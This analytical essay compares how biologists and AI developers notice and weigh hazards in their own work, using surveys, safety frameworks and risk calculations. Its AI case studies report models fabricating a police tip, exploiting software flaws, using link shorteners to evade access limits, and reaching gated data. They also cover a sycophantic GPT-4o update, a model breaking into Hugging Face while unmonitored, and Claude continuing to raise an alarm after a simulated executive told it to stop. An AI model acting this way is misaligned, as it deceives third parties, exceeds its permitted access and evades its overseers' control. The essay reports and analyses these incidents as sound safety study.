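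Greene and colleagues studied one university, and few people answered each question. Only six or seven faculty members compared their behaviour with their own standard for each risk. The frequency scale was also crude, because a scientist might sensibly consider misuse when planning a project or hiring someone rather than once a month. But the main result does not look like self-flattery, since people who wanted to seem virtuous could have claimed to meet the standard they had just set.

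### Is their good opinion of themselves to blame?

None of these studies tested whether the scientists who thought they were the best people missed the most hazards. Greene and colleagues came closest by asking people how well their laboratory handled a risk and how often they considered it, but they did not report whether the answers were related. With about 35 people in each group, they would have had a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.46 or higher. A study would need roughly 190 people to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2.

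The evidence is better that self-image affects whether scientists cooperate. Marris and colleagues cite interviews by McLeish and Nightingale, who found British scientists far more willing to help with biosecurity if others saw them as "guardians" rather than "naïve dupes". Scientists who resent being called dupes may stop listening, but that does not show whether a good opinion of themselves also keeps them from noticing the dangers of their work.

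Hardly anyone in the British seminars knew the standard example, so ignorance explains much of what happened there. It explains less in Switzerland, where Engel-Glatter and Ienca's interviewees all knew about the debate but had not connected it with their own projects. Training might have helped them do so.

However, the American results do not show a simple benefit from training. Most participants had training on accidents and hardly any had training on dangerous information, yet they met their own standard about as often for accidents (7 of 25) as for dangerous information (8 of 28). They considered accidents more often, though, so they may have set a lower standard for information.

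The Swiss interviewees had all thought about accidents, which would be their own failure, but few had thought about how an outsider might misuse their work. This fits poorly with the distortion view, which predicts that people will notice dangers from outsiders more readily than their own mistakes. Strict rules on accidents probably explain why the interviewees paid more attention to them. If so, rules can make well-meaning people consider the mistakes they might make.

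Other results fit the distortion view better. The seminar participants readily suspected unregulated countries but described universities as responsible. Greene and colleagues counted harm by someone inside the laboratory as deliberate misuse, so the participants who never considered deliberate misuse were overlooking their colleagues as well as strangers. De Bruin Cardoso's idea of moral naivety would explain this oversight, but so would a lack of training, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

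Scientists most readily cite career pressure to explain why they neglect risk, though these are only opinions. Participants at one seminar generally agreed that the rule had become "publicise or perish". One participant guessed that the mousepox team knew it probably should hold back its results but would publish after putting in so much work. Most participants in Greene and colleagues' survey thought career pressures discouraged scientists from considering risks or made no difference, and only seven thought these pressures encouraged it.

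Career pressure and self-image may also reinforce each other as a project goes on. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the burden of dealing with dangerous information at 2.39 when designing a project and 3.29 when writing it up. If a scientist first notices a danger when a paper is nearly finished, acknowledging it means risking months of work and admitting to having missed it earlier. That scientist has more reason to decide the danger is small than one who considers the question at the start.

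### Most of this work may be harmless

Perhaps these scientists rarely think about misuse because their work carries little risk of it. Almost all participants in Greene and colleagues' survey worked in laboratories with low or moderate containment. Four worked at the second-highest level and none at the highest. Their belief that they could do little harm may have been accurate, as the Swiss interviewees' probably was. Rappert adds that, according to the director of a major American funder of biodefence research, the National Institutes of Health had not in recent decades decided in hindsight that it should not have funded a project.

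This is a strong reply to anyone who treats every "no" on a survey as a failure to notice danger, but it doesn't show how scientists reach that answer. Suppose one project in 20 is dangerous. A scientist who always says "harmless" without checking will be right 19 times out of 20, and will differ from a colleague who checks carefully only on the dangerous project. Telling the two apart would require comparing their answers with independent assessments of the same projects. The American survey's list of seven kinds of experiment was a rough substitute for such assessments.

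Greene and colleagues suspect that some participants underestimated the risk, because most had no training on dangerous information and rarely or never discussed it in laboratory meetings. They also point out that research can be risky without involving a dangerous pathogen, citing examples such as gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, and computer models of how viruses work. They suggest that scientists run every project through a short checklist, such as one from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office, so that harmless work passes quickly and the few doubtful cases get more attention.

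A checklist would also make scientists look beyond the pathogen they are using. Some of the Swiss interviewees thought their work posed little danger because their pathogen did not infect people, but the mousepox virus does not infect people either.

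## Do AI developers notice the dangers of their own systems?

The heads of AI companies know that AI can be dangerous, and Amodei and Altman both warn about it in public. When these companies miss a hazard, it is seldom because nobody there knew of AI's dangers. By contrast, hardly any of the British biologists in Dando and Rappert's seminars had heard of the mousepox experiment.

But a company risks little by warning about AI in general, where the danger may come from somebody else, whereas a warning about one of its own models a week before launch can stop the launch. A developer could worry about superintelligence and still not notice that a chatbot update was encouraging unhappy people to act on bad impulses. The distortion view predicts that developers will be quicker to see hazards in rivals and hostile users than in their own products.

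### Surveys of AI experts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the views of 1,013 AI experts in the United States with those of 5,410 American adults. The Pew Research Center surveyed the experts between August and October 2024, drawing them from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Fifty-six per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Three quarters of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public.

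Seventy per cent of the experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, a slightly higher share than among the public, and the two groups worried equally about biased decisions. The experts were much less concerned about job losses (25 per cent highly concerned, against 56 per cent of the public) and about AI weakening the connections between people (37 per cent against 57). So they were about as worried as the public about faults in a model's output, which they see in their work, but less worried about changes to other people's lives. This may simply be because they know more. The experts were sometimes less reassuring than the public, with 62 per cent expecting AI to reduce the number of truck drivers, compared with 33 per cent of the public.

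In Pew's survey, six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among experts at private companies, 39 per cent felt the same, a smaller share but still a large minority. Working for a company may lead people to think better of companies. People who already trust companies may also be more likely to work for one, and employees may know about safeguards that academics never see.

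Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found that practitioners were much more pessimistic. Their 2025 survey, with responses mostly from Europe, covered 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI and 212 members of the public. Forty-six per cent of the practitioners thought AI's present effect on society was negative, and 51 per cent expected a negative effect in the longer term. Only a third were hopeful about the longer term, well below the 56 per cent in Pew's survey. The two surveys are hard to compare, because Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts, and asked about the next ten years rather than the next 20. Still, about half of these practitioners thought AI was doing harm, so not everybody in the field assumes that good intentions lead to good results. Loakman and Lin suggest that some of these pessimists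 stay in order to steer AI in a better direction, which is close to Carlsmith's reason for joining Anthropic.

Loakman and Lin also asked whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available data without explicit consent. Thirty-one per cent of practitioners said yes, compared with 4 per cent of the public. Loakman and Lin point to a possible conflict of interest, because practitioners who can develop products faster may earn more. But practitioners differed from the public less on this question than on AI's effects in general, the opposite of what would be expected if they were especially lenient about their own field's conduct. A randomly chosen practitioner would give an answer more favourable to AI than a randomly chosen member of the public about 71 per cent of the time on AI's present effect on society, and about 63 per cent of the time on training data, counting ties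 as half. This comparison is rough, because many people in both groups tied by giving the lowest possible answer on training data.

Many AI researchers also see a substantial risk of catastrophe. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes from AI as bad as human extinction.

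*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 Americans with those expressed in interviews by the 100 people on Time magazine's 2023 list of influential figures in AI. The public feared losing control of AI and saw few benefits, while the influential figures called for regulation and saw many benefits. Among the influential figures, academics and people who were not billionaires had views closer to the public's. Moreira and colleagues suspect that the talk of regulation draws attention away from a wish to make money. That is possible, but Time's journalists tailored each interview to the person's achievements, so a chief executive who didn't mention losing control may not have been asked about it.

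Few of the people in these surveys work at frontier companies. Pew's comparison grouped everyone in private business together, whether they built frontier models or advertising software. Loakman and Lin had only 33 industry respondents before excluding those who knew too little about AI, and they collected little personal information so that people could answer honestly. Time's list included 43 founders or chief executives, but most ran organisations other than frontier companies. None of the surveys asked people to rate the same hazard in their own company's model and in a rival's, which would test the distortion view most directly.

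### Asking people to foresee harms

People who have no stake in an AI product can list its harms quite easily. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops in which 54 people, including company staff, researchers and students, had to imagine that they were developers at the company making the product. For a chatbot that offers companionship and emotional support, teams without AI help came up with 80 risks and 29 benefits.

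Other teams could ask an AI assistant for hints and further ideas. They listed 96 risks and 68 benefits, a fifth more risks and over twice as many benefits as the teams without AI help. They also felt less anxious about the chatbot and more comfortable recommending it to a friend or relative (2.74 on a five-point scale, against 1.97 without AI help). One participant said the exercise highlighted how "engineers and developers are trying hard to mitigate potential risks", although the engineers in question were the participants themselves and nobody had built a safeguard.

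The greater comfort may have been reasonable, because the teams with AI help also thought of more ways to reduce the risks (78 against 54). It may also have come from reading so many benefits, as research on the affect heuristic would predict. The extra comfort did not appear when teams assessed a system for allocating kidney transplants, and there were too few teams to rule out the influence of one enthusiastic group. Still, a company that treats its staff's confidence after a risk exercise as a sign that the product is safe could be mistaken. People's own risks tended to be broader and longer-term than the assistant's, which mostly concerned faults in what the model could do.

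Real developers want their product to succeed. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) describes a half-day session in July 2024 with 13 employees of an Italian digital-services company. The company was testing an AI assistant that would answer staff questions from its internal documents, and a few participants had helped develop the assistant. Each person wrote down risks and recommendations alone, then read them aloud while the others listened and took notes.

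One participant wrote that the desire to prove this AI useful was so great that it sometimes "prevents one from thinking about risks or alternatives". In another note, the most worrying risk was that nobody would use the assistant. Both remarks express hope for the product rather than belief in the writer's own good character. Someone could feel that hope because the product would help colleagues, because their career depended on it, or because the engineering was exciting. The first participant called the project exciting and admired how engineers and designers worked together on it.

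This is one remark from a company that does not build frontier models, and the person who made it had evidently noticed the problem. The exercise also worked despite the pressure. The group worried that the assistant would give people conflicting or outdated information, make them talk to each other less, and discourage questions because employees would think someone was monitoring them. The company used the results to develop the tool further. When Crafa and Scantamburlo ran a shorter version with 20 people at an AI ethics workshop, using an imaginary tutoring system, the participants tended to fall back on stock phrases such as "human in the loop". Having a stake in the product seems to have made the company's staff think about it more concretely, even if it also gave them a reason to overlook its risks.

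### Three hazards that developers missed

We can learn more about working developers from the hazards they have missed. In each of the following cases, the developer published an account of its own mistake. That is to its credit, but it makes the cases an unfair sample, because a company that kept quiet about a similar mistake would not appear here.

A developer can miss a hazard because it was rushed, its tools were weak, or the hazard was new, and the evidence would differ in each case. If the developer was rushed, we would expect more time alone to have revealed the hazard. If its tools were weak, we would expect people to have looked for the hazard and found nothing. If the hazard was new, we would expect nobody elsewhere to have raised it. The developer's belief in its own good intentions is the better explanation when the hazard was easy to see, people in neighbouring fields had already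 warned about it, and nobody looked because of how the developer saw its own purpose.

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used AI to search for new medicines. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons invited it to a conference to discuss how others might misuse such technology. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company's scientists tested such misuse on a computer while preparing their talk, without making anything, and that the results alarmed them.

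In "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" (2022), researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals admitted that they had never considered that their technology could be misused. They knew vaguely that people worried about the security of work with pathogens and toxic chemicals, but thought this did not apply to them because they worked mainly on computers. Even their projects on Ebola and neurotoxins had not made them think of misuse. They had spent decades using computers to improve health and had always aimed to avoid harming people, and they called themselves naive.

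The scientists' belief in their own good intentions explains this case better than haste or weak tools do. They had years to think of the danger, and once somebody asked, they could see it using the software they already had. They may have missed it partly because AI had only recently become good at designing molecules, but biologists had been arguing about dual use for two decades. The scientists themselves explained that they had thought about their work in terms of its purpose.

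However, people have some choice in how they explain their own mistakes, and "we were too intent on doing good" is one of the more flattering explanations. An outsider's question was enough to make the company's scientists recognise the danger, as it was for the Swiss researcher who recognised a possible misuse during Engel-Glatter and Ienca's interview. A lack of training would explain this just as well as too much self-belief would. The company's scientists then warned their whole field and called for better ethical training of science students.

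On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It not only flattered people but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what went wrong.

The problem began in training, where OpenAI scores a model's practice answers and adjusts the model to give more answers like those that score well. For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies to the scoring. People often like to hear that they are right, so these ratings can favor flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement by itself, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

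The update then did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who talk to each model before launch thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good response from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Haste may have mattered a little, since OpenAI expected a fairly subtle change. But the company considered the testers' doubts before overruling them, so another week might not have changed its decision. Weak evaluation tools explain more than haste does. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the launch process, so the testers had only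 a feeling to weigh against quantitative results.

OpenAI's belief in its own good intentions may have made those numbers more persuasive. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company designed ChatGPT's default personality to "reflect our mission" and to be useful and supportive. To a developer with that aim, a user's thumbs-up looks like proof that the model helped. But a company that only wanted people to keep coming back would have welcomed the same thumbs-up, so the decision to launch doesn't show how much was due to benevolence and how much to commercial interest.

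OpenAI's choice of tests is better evidence for the distortion view. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health. It had used its tests for deception and made-up facts, which are faults in the model itself, more to track progress than to stop a release. Guarding launches more firmly against malicious users than against its own mistakes is what one would expect from a developer that trusts itself. Another possible explanation is that it is easier to write a pass-or-fail test for whether a model helps with a dangerous request than for whether it is too agreeable.

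OpenAI reversed the update within days and was unusually frank about an awkward decision. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that the promise had some effect.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of an automated exercise. It reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and filled in the form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

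The police first heard about this from Anthropic on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later. They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), without naming the police department. Anthropic also described models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their web access. Some cases involved websites run by federal, state and local government agencies.

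Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The company acknowledged that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Whoever wrote them apparently hadn't considered that Claude might lie. One possible reason is that Anthropic works hard to give Claude a good character, and people who believe they have succeeded may leave more to its judgment. That would resemble the moral naivety that de Bruin Cardoso found in charities, except that the trust would be in a model rather than a colleague. No published evidence shows that anyone at Anthropic reasoned this way, and a tired engineer could have made the same omission.

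A simpler explanation for the slow detection is that Anthropic's models produce far more text than its staff can read. The company had run into this problem earlier in the summer. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revealed a fourth incident, from January, which that search had missed. Anthropic had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on an AI agent for the search. It found the missing transcripts in August while preparing files for METR, an outside evaluation group that later reviewed its risk report. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2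 million that looked most relevant.

Haste and weak tools explain the missed January incident well, though some of the haste came from a wish to be open. They probably also explain much of the delay over the police tip. Novelty was a weaker excuse in October than in July, because Anthropic had spent months dealing with models that reached real systems during tests.

Anthropic's view of itself might have influenced how it judged the harm. It described the impact of the October cases as minimal, and it was probably right about what had happened. But the false tip did little damage because it ended up as spam, which Anthropic didn't control. A risk assessment mainly needs to consider what would happen if models did such things thousands of times, because some of those tips would reach a detective. A company that thinks of itself as careful may find a harmless outcome more reassuring than it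 should, although any company has reasons to call its mistakes minor.

Anthropic's explanations of these events suggest that it is at least somewhat willing to find fault with itself. In July it said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported. In October it attributed most of the new cases to "persistence", its term for Claude's tendency to work around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. The two explanations covered different incidents, so the second did not revise the first. But the second was less comfortable for Anthropic, since a company can replace a partner more easily than it can change how its models behave. Anthropic said it was modifying its training. It also briefed the White House, notified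 each agency involved, and turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

Some of Anthropic's staff have also imagined their own leaders as the danger. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a test in which Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a fictional version of the company that was about to launch a model despite signs that it had failed a safety test. A simulated Amodei reviewed the evidence, rejected it and told Claude to stop raising the alarm, but Claude continued. The researchers did not take Amodei's good intentions for granted when they wrote the scenario, though it is not evidence of how the real Amodei would act. Including this hazard in a research scenario also does not mean that the company includes it in the risk assessment used to decide whether a model goes on sale.

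## How expected benefits are weighed against risks

A scientist or developer who has noticed a danger still has to decide whether the benefits of the work outweigh it. From 2003, journals and funders in the life sciences set up reviews to make that decision, and the reviewers almost always decided in favour of the work.

### Reviews that found almost nothing of concern

Rappert collected some of the results of biosecurity reviews in 2014. The American Society for Microbiology's journals sent 3 of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts for extra biosecurity review. Nature's publisher received 74,000 biology manuscripts between 2005 and 2008, flagged 28 as having dual-use potential, and rejected none of them for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a large British medical charity, flagged three grant proposals up to the end of 2006 and decided none was a concern overall. It flagged two more between 2009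 and early 2014, and turned both down on grounds of scientific merit. As far as Rappert could tell, no formal review of civilian research since 2003 had ultimately concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits. Yet American spending on biodefence research had grown by billions of dollars since 2001, much of it for the kind of work most likely to raise concern.

Rappert argues that the reviewers' starting assumptions made any other result unlikely. They assumed that research would eventually do good, but expected anyone who saw a risk to prove it. Proof was hard to find because biological attacks are rare and planned in secret. Uncertainty can also favour restriction. After September 2001, governments took sweeping measures against terrorist attacks they considered improbable but potentially disastrous, yet similar uncertainty about research led to hardly any restrictions. A dangerous result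 could even count as a benefit, since it warned governments of a threat and gave other laboratories a reason to study countermeasures.

Reviewers also judged each project alone. Most papers add only a little to what other scientists have published, so defenders of a paper that worries an editor can often reply that earlier work already suggested much the same thing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a line of research leads to ten papers, each with a benefit of 10 units and an expected harm of 12. If a harm of 12 is too small and vague for anyone to prove, reviewers who count only proven harms will approve all ten papers. They will count a total benefit of 100 units, although the expected harm of 120 leaves the world 20 units worse off. Reviewers who considered the whole line of research at the start would weigh all 120 units of harm together, which would be harder to overlook.

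Reviews of single papers can also come very late. In 2005, scientists published the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed 50 to 100 million people, and reported reconstructing it. Rappert notes that these papers followed a long series of funded and published studies, so funders had had years to ask whether anyone should do the work. The US government's biosecurity board (NSABB) voted unanimously to publish the reconstruction. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022) report in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* that the editor of *Science* said he would "have published the paper even if the NSABB had voted otherwise". If he meant it, the board's review could not have changed the outcome.

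The board did once ask two teams to leave details out of their papers, which were on H5N1 bird flu. That was in late 2011, and it reversed itself the following March, citing new information about the dangers and benefits. The vote on one of the papers was 12 to 6. One board member complained that the board had been looking for a way out of a difficult situation more than weighing risks against benefits.

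Another explanation is that very little of the reviewed work was dangerous. A journal article provides only a small part of what someone needs to build a weapon. Marris and colleagues cite research on the American, Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes. These programmes needed different teams of experts for each stage, from research through large-scale production to testing, and had to get those teams to cooperate. If a terrorist group could rarely manage that, 3 manuscripts in 16,000 might be about the right number to examine more closely.

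The journals caught 3 dangerous manuscripts among the 16,000, but the totals don't show how many they missed. If they caught only one in ten, 30 were dangerous. To find out how many were missed, a second panel could reread a random sample, or researchers could submit a few test manuscripts whose dangers they already knew.

In early 2012 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, counted 785 projects that used high-consequence pathogens or toxins. Ten of them, or 1.3 per cent, had the DURC label, nearly 70 times the rate at which the microbiology journals asked for extra review. The two measures differ, but the higher rate for more dangerous material is some evidence that reviewers were paying attention. However, all ten were among the 381 projects that the NIH funded elsewhere, rather than the 404 in its own laboratories. If both groups had been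 equally risky, such a split would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The NIH's own scientists may have been doing safer work, or their work may have been judged more leniently.

Scientists may also have dealt with some dangers before any reviewer saw them. In the 2007 American survey, some respondents had become more guarded about their research or dropped a project because they feared misuse. Rappert also describes a team that found a new type of botulinum toxin that had no treatment. The team consulted federal agencies and in 2013 published its finding without the genetic sequence, which it planned to withhold until an antitoxin existed. These scientists were more cautious than the formal reviews, as one would expect if good intentions help prevent harm.

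The reviews are poor evidence that self-flattery distorts judgment. Editors and funders assumed that other people's research would do good, so if a belief biased them, it was their belief in science rather than in their own character.

Michael Osterholm and David Relman, who had both served on the biosecurity board, argued that the board should err on the side of preventing harm because a pandemic would be so catastrophic and the benefits of the H5N1 work were so unclear. Critics of this precautionary approach reply that people could misuse almost any technology, so precaution would hold back or stigmatise much legitimate work. Evans and colleagues favour some government power to restrict dangerous findings, but warn that repressive governments routinely justify censorship by claiming that what they suppress is dangerous.

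### What AI companies may do if rivals go ahead

Like many of the biologists in the British seminars, AI developers who use the counterfactual argument assume that someone will do the work anyway. They therefore have to show only that the world is safer if they take part than if they leave the work to others, not that the work's benefits exceed its risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both included a version of this reasoning in their frontier safety frameworks.

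Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. But if OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another company has developed or released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements, on three conditions:

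- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause drew criticism when it was new (Fortune, 2025), but the idea behind it is sensible. If a criminal can already get the same help from a model without safeguards, refusing that help protects few people and may inconvenience honest users.

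Many small relaxations can each pass the first condition but together add considerable risk. If one unguarded model created a 5 per cent annual chance of a severe attack, and every further company that relaxed its safeguards added 0.2 percentage points, each company could reasonably call its own addition trivial. Ten of them would raise the risk to 7 per cent. The third condition requires OpenAI's safeguards to be better than the careless company's, but not necessarily good.

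OpenAI also takes rivals into account in its ordinary decisions. When its internal safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI attaches none of the three conditions to that step. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the framework to classify OpenAI's newest model, Astra.

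In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, separates what the company expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't. If one company paused while others carried on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but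 is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic has made three commitments that depend on its competitors. Two apply to "highly capable" models, which can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and the third applies more generally.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads its competitors | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
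| All competitors with such models can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These commitments do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation the counterfactual argument describes. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to.

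Under its own rules, if Anthropic judges that industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly because others are creating risk anyway, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and the trust that elects most of the board's members must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also describe any benefits of advancing the frontier, including those related to its mission and its ability to contribute to safety research. But a company that counts its own position at the frontier as a benefit is partly assuming that its presence there does good, which it still needs to prove.

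Commentators disagreed about the change. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read it as giving up the commitment not to release a potentially unsafe model if someone else had done so first. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay giving an insider's personal views, had already answered that earlier versions of the policy always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would break, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

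If a developer measured how much its model helps an attacker by comparing it with other current models, the measured help would shrink whenever a rival released a dangerous model. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this by using older technology as the baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures the help a model gives novices against the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's suggested baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A reckless rival can't make a company's model seem less capable under these baselines, but it can still affect how strong the company thinks its safeguards need to be.

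A company may hold back even if it hasn't promised to. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. The pause counts against the suspicion that Anthropic rewrote its policy so that it would never have to slow down. But Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it wants, and its old promise was useful mainly for times when it might want to go ahead.

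### How much depends on a company's estimate of its own risk

A short calculation shows what the counterfactual argument needs. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that if a new company stays out of the race, the chance that AI causes a catastrophe is 6 per cent. If the company joins, it has a probability of 0.4 of leading the field, and only the leader's system matters for the risk. Its arrival also makes its rivals hurry, so that if one of them leads, the risk is 7 per cent instead of 6. If r is the risk when the new company leads, the total risk is

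0.4 × r + 0.6 × 7% = 0.4r + 4.2%

Joining lowers the total risk to 5.4 per cent if the company's own risk is 3 per cent, but raises it to 6.2 per cent if its own risk is really 5 per cent. The break-even point is 4.5 per cent. A company can therefore be right that it is more careful than every rival and still do harm by joining, if its extra care doesn't make up for the extra hurry.

The decision about whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends on whether the company's own risk of causing a catastrophe is 3 or 5 per cent, and nobody can measure such a difference. No AI catastrophes have occurred, so the company can't calculate a rate and has to rely on tests, analogies and its opinion of itself. If developers overrate their own morality as most people do, they will tend to underestimate the risk.

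A developer can also underestimate its own risk without overestimating its own benevolence. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI then required closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, which takes about 20 per cent more computing. In the calculation, a developer that underestimates its model's abilities would set r too low, as would one that overestimates its own benevolence.

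The other numbers matter too. Changing one at a time gives these break-even points:

| Change to the example | Highest risk of its own at which the company does no harm by joining |
|---|---|
| No change | 4.5% |
| Rivals hurry more, and their risk rises to 8% | 3.0% |
| The company has only a 0.2 chance of leading | 2.0% |
| Rivals do not hurry, and their risk stays at 6% | 6.0% |
| Rivals copy the company's safeguards, and their risk falls to 5% | 7.5% |

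The last row corresponds to Amodei's "race to the top". If a company improves its rivals' safety enough, it can reduce the total risk even if its own system is more dangerous than theirs used to be. Its influence on others would then matter more than its own virtue. Amodei also accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, which lowers the break-even point. His case therefore depends on the good influence outweighing the harm from this acceleration, and that is as hard to measure as the company's own risk.

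The calculation favours the company by assuming that only the leader's system can cause a catastrophe. If the company's system and a rival's both went into use, with independent risks of 3 and 7 per cent, the total risk would be about 9.8 per cent. The calculation also treats the 6 per cent as fixed, although governments could lower it. If the company could stay out and help pass a law that cut everyone's risk to 4 per cent, joining at 5.4 per cent would be a mistake. A defender could answer that companies at the frontier have more influence over such laws, or that AI's benefits, which the calculation ignores, justify some extra risk.

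The argument also weakens when every company uses it. Suppose several companies each believe that their own risk is 3 per cent and everyone else's is 6, when all of them have a risk of 6. Each has a good reason, by its own estimate, to join. If the resulting hurry raises everyone's risk to 7 per cent, the world is worse off, and no company has displaced a more careless one.

### The unilateralist's curse

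Unbiased companies can still take too many risks as a group. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The problem arises when any one of several people or organisations can take an action that affects everybody, without the others' agreement.

Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model would do more harm than good, and that five developers could each release one. All five mean well and consider the question honestly, but each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the release safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 59 per cent. The chance that at least one releases the model is therefore

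1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to release a model, the chance that at least one will release it is 41 per cent. The harm can occur even if none of them is selfish or vain, because the most over-optimistic developer can release the model on its own. With ten developers, the chance would be 65 per cent. For five developers to bring it down to 10 per cent, each would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 2 per cent. Developers' good opinion of themselves can add to the problem. If it raised each one's chance of error to 15 per cent, the chance that at least one of the five would release the model would rise to 56 per cent.

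The figure of 41 per cent depends on the developers' errors being independent, which is unlikely in AI because companies read the same research, run similar tests and hire one another's staff. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of a release would be only 10 per cent, but their agreement that a model was safe would be no better evidence than one company's judgement.

The example also assumes that a single release is enough to do the harm. That is a fair assumption about publishing the recipe for a deadly virus or letting people download a dangerous model, because nobody can take either back. It fits less well when a company runs the model on its own computers and can withdraw it, as OpenAI began to do within days with its flattering version of GPT-4o. A quick withdrawal can limit gradual harm, but it would not help if the model had already done something irreversible.

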